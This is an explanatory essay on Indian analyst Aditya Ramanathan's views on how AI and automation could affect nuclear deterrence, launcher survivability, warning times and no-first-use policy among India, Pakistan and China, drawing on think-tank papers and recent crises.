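# Aditya Ramanathan on AI, automation and strategic stability in a nuclear South Asia

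## Ramanathan's work and the nuclear balance among India, Pakistan and China

Aditya Ramanathan is an Indian analyst of nuclear weapons policy, military technology and outer space at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He heads a programme there that studies, among other things, how artificial intelligence (AI) and remotely piloted vehicles will change India's armed forces. India, Pakistan and China all have nuclear weapons, and India has fought wars with the other two and still disputes territory with them. AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war among the three depends a good deal on how their arsenals already influence one another.

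### Career and publications

Ramanathan is Chairperson of the Advanced Military Technology and Outer Space Programme, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Advanced Military Technologies and Outer Space* page in early December 2026. He was listed as "Associate Fellow" in the heading and "Research Fellow" in the text on the institution's older biography page, *Aditya Ramanathan*, which was still online a year earlier. He trained as a journalist, worked at the business newspaper Mint and researched colonial-era Indian military history, according to an early version of the programme page, *Advanced Military Technologies*.

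His main nuclear publications are about whether states should use nuclear weapons first. He wrote *Nuclear First Use – A Critique* (June 2019) with Shibani Mehta and Kunaal Kini, and *The US & No First Use* (November 2021) with Aditya Pareek. He also edited an anthology, *The Sheathed Sword*, with Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general who has directed the Takshashila Institution's strategic studies programme. His other papers in Takshashila's *Research* catalogue cover space stations, human spaceflight, the governance of the Moon, India's Arctic policy and biological weapons.

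He has also discussed China's arsenal on Takshashila's podcast, Takshashila Dispatch. In *How Does China Think About Nuclear War?*, he and his colleagues Suyash Desai and Manoj Kewalramani considered whether China's new missile silos were a sign of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. He also hosted *China's New Missile Silos*, about what the silos meant for China's rivalries with the United States and India.

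The catalogue, which runs from June 2019 to December 2024 and leaves out newspaper columns and interviews, contains no research paper on AI under Ramanathan's name. Its one AI paper, *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024), is by two of his colleagues. They thank him for his contributions and feedback, but that does not make their conclusions his. Nor can he be assumed to share the conclusions of later Takshashila work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Adya Madhavan is the sole author of *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (2025), and the Takshashila Institution's November 2025 policy proposal, *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), carries no author's name.

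The survey's definitions are still useful. Madhavan and Sahu call a system automated when it follows rules that its programmers fixed in advance, and autonomous when it has latitude in how it performs a task; most military AI falls between the two. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, that spreads into other machines and changes what those machines can do, and they reject the common comparison with nuclear weapons. On that view, AI would affect nuclear deterrence through the satellites, missiles and command posts that states already have.

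The programme page also advertises work on "strategic stability" and on a "nuclear trilemma" between India, China and Pakistan, but lists no author for either. Ramanathan's co-editor, Menon, is the sole author of the trilemma paper, *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and Accidental War* (2022). The strategic stability title does not appear among Ramanathan's papers in the catalogue, and there is no good reason to credit him with it.

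### Stability between two nuclear-armed states

Two hypothetical hostile states, A and B, have 50 nuclear warheads each. If A struck first, it could find and destroy 60 per cent of B's warheads. B would have 20 left, enough to wreck A's largest cities, so A has nothing to gain from attacking. B's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability.

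If A then acquires better satellites and more accurate missiles, it could destroy 96 per cent of B's warheads. Two would survive, and missile defences might stop those. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. In a crisis, A's leaders might think that a single strike would end the danger. B's leaders could make the same calculation and might prefer to fire their weapons before they lose them. The two sides would no longer have crisis stability, in which neither feels pressed to strike first, even though neither wanted a war. In a policy brief, the Indian nuclear analyst Manpreet Sethi (2026) writes that anything that lets one side do harm without fear of retaliation can cause crisis instability. She adds that military uses of AI have already raised such fears.

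B's problem continues after the crisis ends. If only 4 per cent of its force would survive an attack, B needs 500 warheads to be sure of keeping 20. A will see the new missiles being deployed and has to ask whether a neighbour with 500 warheads means only to retaliate. Strategic stability is the broader condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive either to strike first or to build up their arsenals quickly, and A and B no longer meet either requirement.

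A less alarming option for B is to make its 50 warheads harder to find, for instance by putting some in submarines. This improves survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to command them, remain usable after an attack. Command matters as much as the weapons, since 20 intact warheads are of no use to B if nobody is left who can order their launch. Neither government knows the real percentages, so B has to plan against the best performance it thinks A might achieve. A rumour of better Indian, Chinese or American sensors can therefore have some of the same effect as the sensors themselves.

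### Arsenals and declared doctrines

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals, estimated that India had 190 warheads, Pakistan 170 and China 620 in 2026. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* reported these figures and an outside estimate that India had deployed 12 warheads on missiles. *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, an analysis by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, gives an outside estimate of 180 for India's total the year before and notes that the Indian government has confirmed neither the deployment nor any change of doctrine.

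India's nuclear doctrine dates from January 2003, when the cabinet's security committee published a short statement. It commits India to no first use, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. The one declared exception is that India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. The statement also set up a Nuclear Command Authority, which Ramana and Borja (2019) describe in *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*. Only its Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A second council under the national security adviser carries out the orders, and the military's Strategic Forces Command manages the arsenal.

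For many years India reportedly backed these rules by keeping the parts of its nuclear weapons separate. The atomic energy department held the fissile cores, the defence research organisation held the rest of each warhead, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft, so none of them could launch alone. Ramana and Borja think this may be changing. India now tests Agni missiles from sealed canisters, which make most sense for quick launching if the warhead is already on the missile. SIPRI's estimate of 12 mounted warheads also suggests a change. None of this breaks the no-first-use pledge, but outsiders have to rely more on India's word and less on the time that assembly would take.

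Pakistan has refused to make such a pledge. Debak Das (2025) explains in *Cascades of Competition* that its doctrine of "full-spectrum deterrence" allows the first use of short-range battlefield nuclear weapons against an invading Indian army. The doctrine is meant to offset India's larger conventional forces. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who helped design it, said in 2015 that Pakistan developed the short-range Nasr missile because some people in India were looking for room to fight a conventional war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with conventional weapons, and Das concludes that each now believes such room exists.

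China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and unlike India, it makes no exception for chemical or biological attack. Under these policies, a war between China and India should stay conventional. Das reports that scholars now doubt whether either government would keep its promise under the pressure of war. The doubt about India is strongest with regard to Pakistan, because India has been developing accurate, responsive missiles suited to counterforce, which analysts tend to associate with striking first.

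### How the three rivalries connect

The three-way problem starts outside the region. According to Das, the United States is modernising its arsenal with China and Russia in mind. China, which has far fewer warheads than the United States, is building about 350 new missile silos and may have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. India, which has a disputed border with China, is responding by working on forces that could survive a Chinese attack and reach Chinese cities. Pakistan then strengthens its own forces in response to India's. Das calls this a cascade. He doubts that any of the four is seeking superiority, and thinks each is trying not to fall further behind the state above it.

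India's missile programme can make its nuclear balance with China more stable while making the one with Pakistan less so. In March 2024 India tested an Agni-V missile, which has a stated range of 5,000 kilometres, with technology that allows a single missile to carry several warheads to different targets. This strengthens India's ability to retaliate against China, because even if only a few missiles survived a first strike, they could still get some warheads past Chinese defences. China has less reason to attack if it expects retaliation. But most of India's deployed nuclear force can already reach all of Pakistan, and Pakistani planners cannot be sure that warheads built with China in mind would be aimed only at China. In terms of the two-state example, the share of Pakistan's 170 warheads that an Indian first strike might destroy appears to rise. Pakistan can respond by building more warheads,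 dispersing those it has, or preparing to use them earlier, the last of which is dangerous in a crisis.

Conversely, if India capped its arsenal to reassure Pakistan, its leaders would have less confidence in their ability to retaliate against China's growing force. An article about India's first missile submarine in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the task as building enough to make Chinese decision-makers afraid without sending Islamabad into a panic. This is hard to do even with submarines, the classic way to make a nuclear force survivable. The missiles on India's first two have a range of only 750 kilometres, which, as Das notes, severely limits their use against China.

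The three countries' nuclear decisions are less closely linked than the word "trilemma" suggests. Beijing does not regard India as a nuclear peer and builds its arsenal with the United States in mind, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #268*. Indian restraint would therefore probably do little to slow China's buildup. Pakistan has no quarrel with China's arsenal. It has benefited from Chinese nuclear and missile assistance, as Sethi (2024) notes in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*. Menon accordingly treats China–India and India–Pakistan as structurally separate but connected pairs, and he finds shared beliefs about nuclear doctrine only between China and India.

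There is also some reason to doubt the last link. Kidwai explained the Nasr missile by pointing to Indian plans for conventional war, not to Indian missiles aimed at China. Pakistan would probably want battlefield nuclear weapons even if China did not exist. The cascade better explains the pressure on Pakistan's longer-range forces, where India's improvements threaten to widen the gap. The governments could at least tell one another which weapons are meant for whom, but they have no regular forum for doing so. Tanvi Kulkarni notes in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, a report on a 2022 workshop, that southern Asia has no equivalent of the nuclear policy dialogues that the superpowers held during the Cold War.

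### Ramanathan's comment on India's arsenal

Ramanathan comes closest to this three-way argument in a comment to The New Indian Express, published on 4 July 2024 in Bala Chauhan's *Rise in N-warheads to check China's buildup* (2024). None of the research papers that Takshashila lists under his name sets it out. SIPRI had just raised its estimate of India's arsenal. Ramanathan called the new figure an "educated guess based on limited information" and said that most studies put the total between 150 and 200 warheads. If there was an increase at all, he said, it was a direct response to China. He referred to the three large silo fields that came to light in western China in 2021, in remarks that The Indian Panorama reprinted under the same title.

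Ramanathan applies the second-strike argument to India, reasoning that it must ensure enough of its forces could survive a Chinese first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. He judged India's response "cautious and well-reasoned", as quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *Aditya Ramanathan quoted in the TNIE on India’s military buildup*. The quoted remarks cover the China–India link of the cascade but not how Pakistan would read the same buildup, so they do not show that he endorses the whole chain.

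The word "cautious" fits the size of India's arsenal well. SIPRI's estimate of it rose by about ten warheads between 2025 and 2026, and India has fewer than a third as many as China. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy brief also calls India's nuclear strategy relatively cautious. The Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* describes a "slow but steady" modernisation, though India's planners have yet to decide how many weapons would be enough.

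A count of warheads does not show differences in the kind of weapon. Missiles with several warheads, canisters that permit a faster launch and greater accuracy at short range all change what India could do in the first hour of a war. Ramanathan was answering a question about the count, but a Pakistani officer estimating how much of his own force would survive an Indian attack would care at least as much about these capabilities.

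## How AI could affect the survival of nuclear forces and the time to decide

Satellites, accurate missiles and quick-launch canisters already let one government threaten another's nuclear weapons. AI could help an attacker combine them and change how long the other side's leaders have to decide. Ramanathan has written briefly about the first effect and hardly at all about the second.

### Ramanathan's argument

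In a passage on "technological disruption" in *Nuclear First Use*, Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini (2019) argue that states can put AI into every part of a nuclear force: surveillance, weapons guidance, early warning, and command and control. They add that AI systems are prone to crippling failures with unpredictable consequences. They conclude that if states also threaten to use nuclear weapons first, governments will worry more about whether their own weapons would survive and will feel pressure to build larger and more sophisticated forces.

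In the same paper, however, Ramanathan and his co-authors doubt that a disarming first strike would tempt a rational leader, because the chance that "even a handful" of missiles might escape would make any attacker hesitate. Even if they are right, better surveillance would probably still frighten defenders, because they have to plan for the worst while an attacker has to be nearly certain that the strike would work.

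Ramanathan and Pareek (2021) argue in *The US & No First Use* that a state that has renounced first use only has to protect its own forces, so it does not need the extensive surveillance or highly accurate missiles that a first strike requires. They are right about what such a state needs, but it may want the same equipment for conventional war. An Indian radar satellite used to find Pakistani tanks can also detect missile trucks, and Pakistan cannot tell from the satellite's orbit which of the two India is looking for.

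Ramanathan makes far fewer testable claims about decision support and autonomy. He and his co-authors list command and control among the possible uses of AI, but they do not discuss software that recommends actions to commanders, or the tendency to trust it too much. In his column on drones for the news site Moneycontrol, summarised on the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page, he discusses how India should acquire them and recommends joint ventures over self-reliance.

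The most relevant part of the 2019 paper is its list of Cold War false alarms. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. More false alarms followed in 1980, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip. In September 1983 a Soviet officer decided that the missiles on his screen were not real, and the paper credits his judgement. These cases support the premise that warning systems fail, and they suggest that it is valuable to have a sceptical person assess the warnings. Because none of the systems used AI, the cases cannot show whether AI would fail more often.

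### Finding launchers and submarines

A truck-mounted missile survives by hiding and moving. To destroy it, an attacker has to find the truck, recognise it, follow it and hit it before it drives off. Radar satellites can watch its garrison at night and through cloud. Radio intercepts may show that a unit has left, and a drone can then search the roads and bridges strong enough to carry a heavy launcher. Each source is weak alone, and analysts are slow to compare them by hand. AI could compare them continuously and pick out the few places that deserve a closer look.

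Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) puts this first among four ways in which AI could unsettle deterrence. The other three are doubts about whether command networks are secure, less time to make decisions, and overestimates of what a rival's AI can do. She warns that a country that fears for its retaliatory force may keep its weapons on high alert in peacetime, which risks accidents.

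The attacker's information also becomes outdated quickly. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher covers almost five kilometres in seven minutes, so a satellite image that was correct when the attacker fired may be useless when the weapon lands. The attacker has to keep tracking the launcher or predict where it will go. AI might help with both, but it cannot put a drone over well-defended territory or a satellite overhead at the right moment.

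Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radar hardly penetrate seawater. Navies mostly listen for them, and a quiet submarine may make no sound that reaches a distant microphone. Software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches the microphone. Sethi mentions AI tracking missile submarines in the deep ocean as a prospect that analysts envisage, not something any navy has done. India's more ordinary problem is that it has few missile submarines. If only one is at sea, an opponent who follows it out of port has found the whole undersea force.

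### How many launchers would survive

In an example with invented figures, a country has 40 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, four launchers survive. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. If better surveillance raises the attacker's chance against each launcher to 98 per cent, the average number of survivors falls to 0.8 and the chance that none survives rises to about 45 per cent.

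| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | How the attempts are related | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | Independent | 4 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 98% | Independent | 0.8 | 45% |
| 80 | 98% | Independent | 1.6 | 20% |
| 40 | 90% | All succeed or all fail | 4 | 90% |

An improvement of eight percentage points against each launcher makes the attacker about 30 times as likely to destroy all 40, but the chance of doing so is still below 50 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need to succeed against each launcher about 99.7 per cent of the time, and could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. This supports Ramanathan's point about a handful of missiles, at least if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

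The launchers' chances of survival probably would not be independent. All 40 may use the same type of radio, leave their garrisons in the same pattern or depend on the same headquarters. If an attacker uses AI to discover one such shared feature, it can find many launchers at once. In the extreme case in the table's last row, the attacker's method works against every launcher nine times out of ten and against none the tenth time. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being hit, and an average of four still survive, but the chance of a complete disarming strike rises from 1.5 to 90 per cent. A defender who relies on the figure that assumes independence could badly overestimate its own safety.

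The attacker has a similar problem, because in the tenth case all 40 launchers survive and can fire back. A single kind of camouflage that the attacker's software has never seen could cause this, and nobody would know until afterwards. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, discusses the difficulty of adapting AI to military deception in *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a War on the Rocks podcast episode. The episode also covers a world in which deception has the advantage. Decoys help even when they fool the software only some of the time. If 40 launchers are hidden among 40 convincing fakes and the attacker can hit only 40 targets, about 20 real launchers will escape attack.

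Dispersal also works, as the table's third row shows, but scattered launchers need more guards and more communications, and an adversary could intercept any radio message. Varying radios, routes and hiding places may be a better use of money than buying more of the same launcher, since it directly reduces the correlation.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, the American national security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider the most extreme version of the threat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the full range of mental work. Some theorists think it could end a rival's ability to retaliate by finding and destroying all its weapons at once, disabling its command networks, or greatly improving missile defences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. In the conventional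 theory they describe, nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger state can extort. Once both sides have them, the outcome of a confrontation depends less on which is more powerful than on which will take the greater risk, and a state fighting for its territory or its regime will risk a great deal.

Ramanathan's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will let India attack Pakistan, or China attack India, without fear of nuclear retaliation. It is less reassuring about a crisis. A leader who thinks nuclear war can still be avoided will compare a first strike with peace, and even four surviving missiles make the strike look insane. But a leader convinced that the other side is about to fire will compare four incoming missiles with 40, and a first strike may then look like the better choice. The "probably" in the episode's title is also better justified for large arsenals than for small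 ones, because an attacker is less likely to miss something when there are only a few dozen launchers to find.

Beliefs about AI can themselves cause harm. Sethi cites a 2018 RAND report suggesting that AI might be destabilising because it works just well enough to create uncertainty. Some Pakistani analysts already take the threat seriously. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), researchers at a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, list AI-led weapons alongside hypersonic missiles, cyber capabilities and missile defences as dangers to nuclear security.

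### China's silos and launch on warning

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker hardly needs AI to find them. They can still protect a force if there are many of them and the attacker does not know which ones hold missiles. The alternative is launch on warning, which means firing the missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. When satellite images showed that China was building hundreds of silos, outsiders could therefore interpret them either as a way to hide which silos held missiles or as preparation for launch on warning.

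Ramanathan and two colleagues discussed the silos in an episode of the Takshashila Dispatch, after a report that China was doubling their number. The episode's description does not attribute a view to any of the three. In their 2021 paper, Ramanathan and Pareek conclude that China is probably trying to make its arsenal more survivable and is unlikely to be seeking to win a nuclear war against the United States. They describe the expansion as largely "along expected lines", except for two developments that could be destabilising: a possible move to launch on warning, and missiles that crews can switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads.

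Launch on warning keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but they cannot be recalled once launched, so the decision depends on the sensors being right. AI would make the posture more practical by sorting radar and satellite data faster. That would be welcome if it caught errors like the 1979 tape, but much less so if it led a government to believe it could safely rely on a posture it would otherwise have rejected.

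USIP (2025), a report from the United States Institute of Peace, notes that the Indian government had not responded publicly to China's nuclear expansion and regarded China's no-first-use policy as relatively stable. A much larger Chinese arsenal with launch-on-warning elements could make India more concerned. Chinese missiles on alert against the United States would also be on alert near India, and an Indian missile test or a malfunctioning sensor could then be more dangerous than it is now.

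### Seven minutes in March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said that its air defences picked up the missile over India at 6.43 pm and that it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them.

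A ballistic missile would also take about seven minutes to fly between Islamabad and New Delhi, which are roughly 700 kilometres apart. If one ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, the flight time on the most efficient path is the square root of twice the distance divided by the acceleration of gravity, or a little over six minutes.

A government that wanted to respond before impact would have to complete four steps in that time. Its sensors must detect the missile, officers must verify that it is real and work out where it is going, leaders must deliberate, and their order must reach the people who would carry it out. If detection takes one minute, verification two and transmission of the order one, the leaders have three minutes to deliberate, provided they are already on the line. Software that halved the time for detection and verification would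 give them another minute and a half.

The best argument for AI in early warning is that faster analysis could leave leaders more time to decide. Sethi accepts this, but she worries that each side will use the faster analysis to act sooner, speeding up the whole conflict. She contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it gave both governments time to find a political way out.

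A faster warning is also little help if it is false. In another invented example, a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. During a crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in ten thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. If a second system with the same error rates also sounds, and it makes its errors independently of the first, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if both systems rely on the same AI model or the same forged data, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. An officer who sees two matching warnings may not know whether they are independent.

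Automation bias makes this worse. In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026), the independent analyst Sahar Khan argues that commanders in a fast cross-border exchange might have only seconds to check a threat. A misread radar track, a fake signal or a swarm of drones could mislead them, and they might retaliate before political leaders can step in. She thinks AI can matter even if it stays out of nuclear command, as long as leaders come to believe that the other side can find their air bases, command centres or missile units.

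Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists similar dangers, including machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. He ties the riskiest forms of automation to governments that lack confidence in their second-strike forces. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of an attack has more reason to let machines act quickly than one that trusts its submarines to retaliate later. Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, is some evidence for this link, because the Soviet Union built it out of fear that an American strike would kill its leadership.

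Horowitz's condition seems to explain more than speed alone does, and the 2022 accident fits it. Pakistan had about seven minutes' warning and did not fire back. One missile in peacetime could not disarm it, so it could wait until after the crash to find out what had happened. Its government then complained that India had been slow to explain, and its national security adviser questioned whether India could handle such technology safely. Restraint would have been much harder if a few dozen missiles had arrived during a war. AI played no known part in either the launch or Pakistan's restraint, so the case is evidence about accidents and short flight times and only indirectly about automation.

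### What China and India have integrated

Saalman's SIPRI study, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports. China has gone further than India in using AI, according to the study. Saalman links AI to the guidance and manoeuvring of hypersonic glide vehicles and the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. She also links it to radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, where it supports decisions and awareness of the surroundings.

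China is also thought to be building a layered network of long-range radars and warning satellites. According to a 2024 American report that Saalman cites, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. AI could speed up the analysis before such an order. Saalman treats this as a likely benefit, and does not report that China has let a machine make the decision. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to improve stability. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give more credible information to governments that distrust each other, and that a state could respond to the threat to its missiles by strengthening its silos.

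There is less evidence of AI in India's nuclear forces. Saalman finds it in the production of Agni and Prithvi missiles, in equipment for India's Rafale fighters and in a system for managing warships, including nuclear vessels. She also lists drones and underwater vehicles for surveillance, decoy and strike missions. But using AI to build missiles is very different from using it to advise on when to launch them, and Saalman judges that India's work on AI weapons is "not strongly nuclear-related", though it could have nuclear uses later.

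Ramanathan's first premise, that states can put AI into every aspect of their nuclear forces, therefore describes what is possible better than what India has done. But the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is hard to enforce. The American air force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. The association adds that the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. An AI tool that an air force bought to sort conventional radar data could influence a nuclear warning without anyone having decided that it should.

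Saalman's survey does not cover Pakistan. Khan reports that the Pakistan Air Force has set up AI research centres. Khan also reports that in February 2026 the air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target. These are also conventional forces.

### The May 2025 conflict

The four days of fighting in May 2025 came closest to testing these fears in practice. India and Pakistan both used many drones. India sent decoy and jamming drones ahead of its attack drones, according to Gateway House's *Drones are the game-changer* (2025). Rahul Verma, a retired Indian naval officer, writes in *AI, Drones & The New No War No Peace* (2025) that Indian drones hit radars near Lahore on 8 May and that Pakistan replied with waves of its own drones.

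Judging by the drones, this seems a more modest change than the arrival of AI warfare that some Indian writers have described. *Metal Minds and Machine Soldiers* (Yadav, 2025), an article by a retired colonel, points to AI-driven drones and autonomous weapons as signs of a profound change. But operators fly the Heron, an Israeli surveillance drone, by remote control. The Israeli-made Harop can home in on a radar's emissions and crash into it, but by Madhavan and Sahu's definitions this is closer to automation than to autonomy, because the drone is mostly following a rule that programmers fixed in advance. Indian Army officers later said that AI software had helped them sort intelligence and sensor data. This kind of decision support may have sped up targeting, but it is very hard to tell from outside how much difference it made.

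Missiles probably did more than AI to raise the nuclear danger. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials indicated that the country's nuclear command body would meet, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. Accurate conventional missiles could have caused this alarm without AI.

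False reports added to the confusion, most of them without any clear use of AI. Indian television channels announced an attack on Karachi's port that had not happened. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, which the Indian Air Force denied. AI was clearly involved in one case, a deepfake video in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Sethi warns about a more dangerous version, a forged video of a national leader making a nuclear threat. The 2025 fake misled some journalists, but there is no public evidence that it moved either government closer to using nuclear weapons.

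Khan rightly cites the conflict as proof of how quickly a crisis can intensify. It is weaker evidence for her claim that AI speeds up escalation, because the drones, missiles and rumours would have produced much of the same speed without AI. The fighting also stopped after four days without either side using nuclear weapons. As far as anyone outside knows, neither government had to decide within seven minutes whether a nuclear attack was real.

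## No first use and human control as remedies

Ramanathan's answer to these dangers is mostly about nuclear policy, not AI. He wants every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Proposals to keep machines out of the launch decision have come from other analysts, including some of his colleagues at Takshashila.

### The argument against first use

In *Nuclear First Use*, Ramanathan and colleagues consider six purposes that a first-use threat might serve, from disarming an opponent to protecting an ally or conquering territory. They think the threat serves nearly all of these purposes badly, mainly because it is hard to believe. A state that fires first at a nuclear-armed opponent invites retaliation and ends up worse off. They compare the state to an outlaw who pulls the pin on a grenade when a lawman catches him, a threat that works only if the lawman thinks the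 outlaw would rather die than go to jail.

Governments build battlefield nuclear weapons, such as Pakistan's Nasr, partly because a small strike on an invading army looks less suicidal than an attack on a city. Ramanathan and his co-authors doubt that this solves the problem. Heavy casualties could make the invader want revenge instead of a ceasefire. The defender also has to divert conventional troops to guard the weapons, so the weapons save less money than their supporters expect.

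This argument has a tension. The authors think a small chance of a few missiles surviving is enough to deter a first strike. By the same reasoning, a small chance that Pakistan would use a battlefield weapon may be enough to deter an Indian invasion. In May 2025 Pakistan's threat did not stop India from striking air bases, which supports the authors' view that nuclear threats lose credibility when the stakes are limited. But India did not send an army across the border, which is the attack Pakistan most wants to deter.

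Two years later, Ramanathan and Pareek built on this criticism by proposing that India press for a global agreement in which all eight states that openly have nuclear weapons would renounce first use. They saw an opportunity in the United States' review of its nuclear policy. President Biden had said that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter or answer a nuclear attack. India would also try to reassure Japan, Australia and other American allies, some of whom feared that renouncing first use would weaken the American commitment to defend them.

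Ramanathan and Pareek present AI as a reason to prefer a no-first-use pledge to traditional arms control. Treaties that limit particular weapons often depend on checking compliance, which they expect to become harder as states put AI into their nuclear forces. An inspector who can count missiles still cannot see what software will do in a war. A no-first-use agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't require states to give up any weapons, though nobody can verify a promise about intentions either. This is the closest Ramanathan comes to a recommendation on AI, as his signed nuclear papers propose no rule for how armed forces should use it.

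Ramanathan and Pareek also expect a global agreement to reverse the region's arms competition. China would worry less about losing its forces and might slow its buildup. India could then limit its own arsenal, and Pakistan would have less reason to expand. Of the work Ramanathan wrote or co-wrote, this passage states the three-way chain most clearly. The first link is doubtful because Chinese planners would still see American sensors and accurate missiles, and might not trust a promise that Washington could withdraw. In any case, the Biden administration finished its review in 2022 without renouncing first use.

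Ramanathan has also defended India's existing pledge. In August 2019, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, suggested that its future would depend on circumstances. Ramanathan replied in an opinion article for The Wire, *The Case Against Weakening India's No First Use Policy*, which warned that India might dilute the pledge and gain nothing tangible in return. He contributed to *NPT RevCon Shows Why NPT Should Give Way* (2022), a Takshashila Institution brief that Shrikrishna Upadhyaya compiled. Upadhyaya argues there that asking states to give up first use is more realistic than asking them to give up nuclear weapons.

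Menon and Ramanathan's 2022 anthology, *The Sheathed Sword*, discusses the idea at greater length. According to the book's description on the Takshashila Institution's website, the rising danger is nuclear use through some mixture of miscommunication, misjudgement, misperception and accident, and deliberate attack is less likely. The contributors disagree about whether a global pledge is feasible or even desirable. They include Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose claims about missile accuracy the 2019 paper disputes, and Matthew Kroenig, whom it cites as a proponent of nuclear superiority. Menon is listed as a contributor but Ramanathan is not, so the essays are poor evidence of Ramanathan's own views.

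### Waiting out an alarm

A government that plans only to retaliate can wait for an explosion before it responds, so it will discover a false alarm when no missile lands. If it plans to fire before impact, it has to decide within minutes whether the warning is real. Ramanathan and colleagues recount a false alarm from 1960, when American warning systems mistook the moon rising over Norway for a massive Soviet missile attack.

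Firing at once on an alarm is better than waiting only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the extra harm a country suffers by waiting if the attack is real, and W is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of a single warning system, L would have to be more than about ten times W. That is hard to imagine, because an accidental nuclear war would be about as bad as anything that could follow from waiting. If a second system agrees and the probability rises to 99 per cent, L needs to be only about 1 per cent of W.

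A survivable force keeps L small because the country can retaliate just as well an hour or a day later. Its leaders can therefore wait even when the alarm looks almost certainly real, and they have much less use for faster software.

A no-first-use pledge does not by itself give leaders time to decide. A state could promise no first use and still plan to launch on warning, as China may be doing, on the theory that it would be retaliating against missiles already in flight. If it launched on a false warning, it would break its promise without meaning to. Ramanathan and Pareek say that a no-first-use state should ideally have diverse, survivable forces at low levels of alert. Such forces give leaders more time, and the pledge makes it easier to justify keeping them at low alert.

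They also acknowledge that the policy nearly always assumes that a country's weapons and command system can survive a first strike. AI-assisted surveillance could undermine that assumption. If Indian leaders believed that China could find most of their launchers, L would rise and waiting would seem reckless. India might then formally keep its pledge but put its missiles on higher alert. Raja Menon (2026), a retired rear admiral (not Ramanathan's co-editor), warns that India must re-examine the language of its 2003 doctrine if technology is eroding belief in its deterrent.

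Sethi is more confident, arguing that even an attacker with AI could never be certain of preventing retaliation, and that this uncertainty preserves the foundation of deterrence. But her claim applies to countries with "reasonably secure" forces, and India, which has few missile submarines, has a smaller margin of safety than the United States.

The objection is serious, but it does not justify first use. A country with vulnerable weapons already has a reason to fire early, and threatening to do so would give its opponent another reason to attack. The country would do better to spend money on decoys, dispersal and submarines. Ramanathan's remedy therefore depends more on continued military spending than the simplicity of a pledge suggests.

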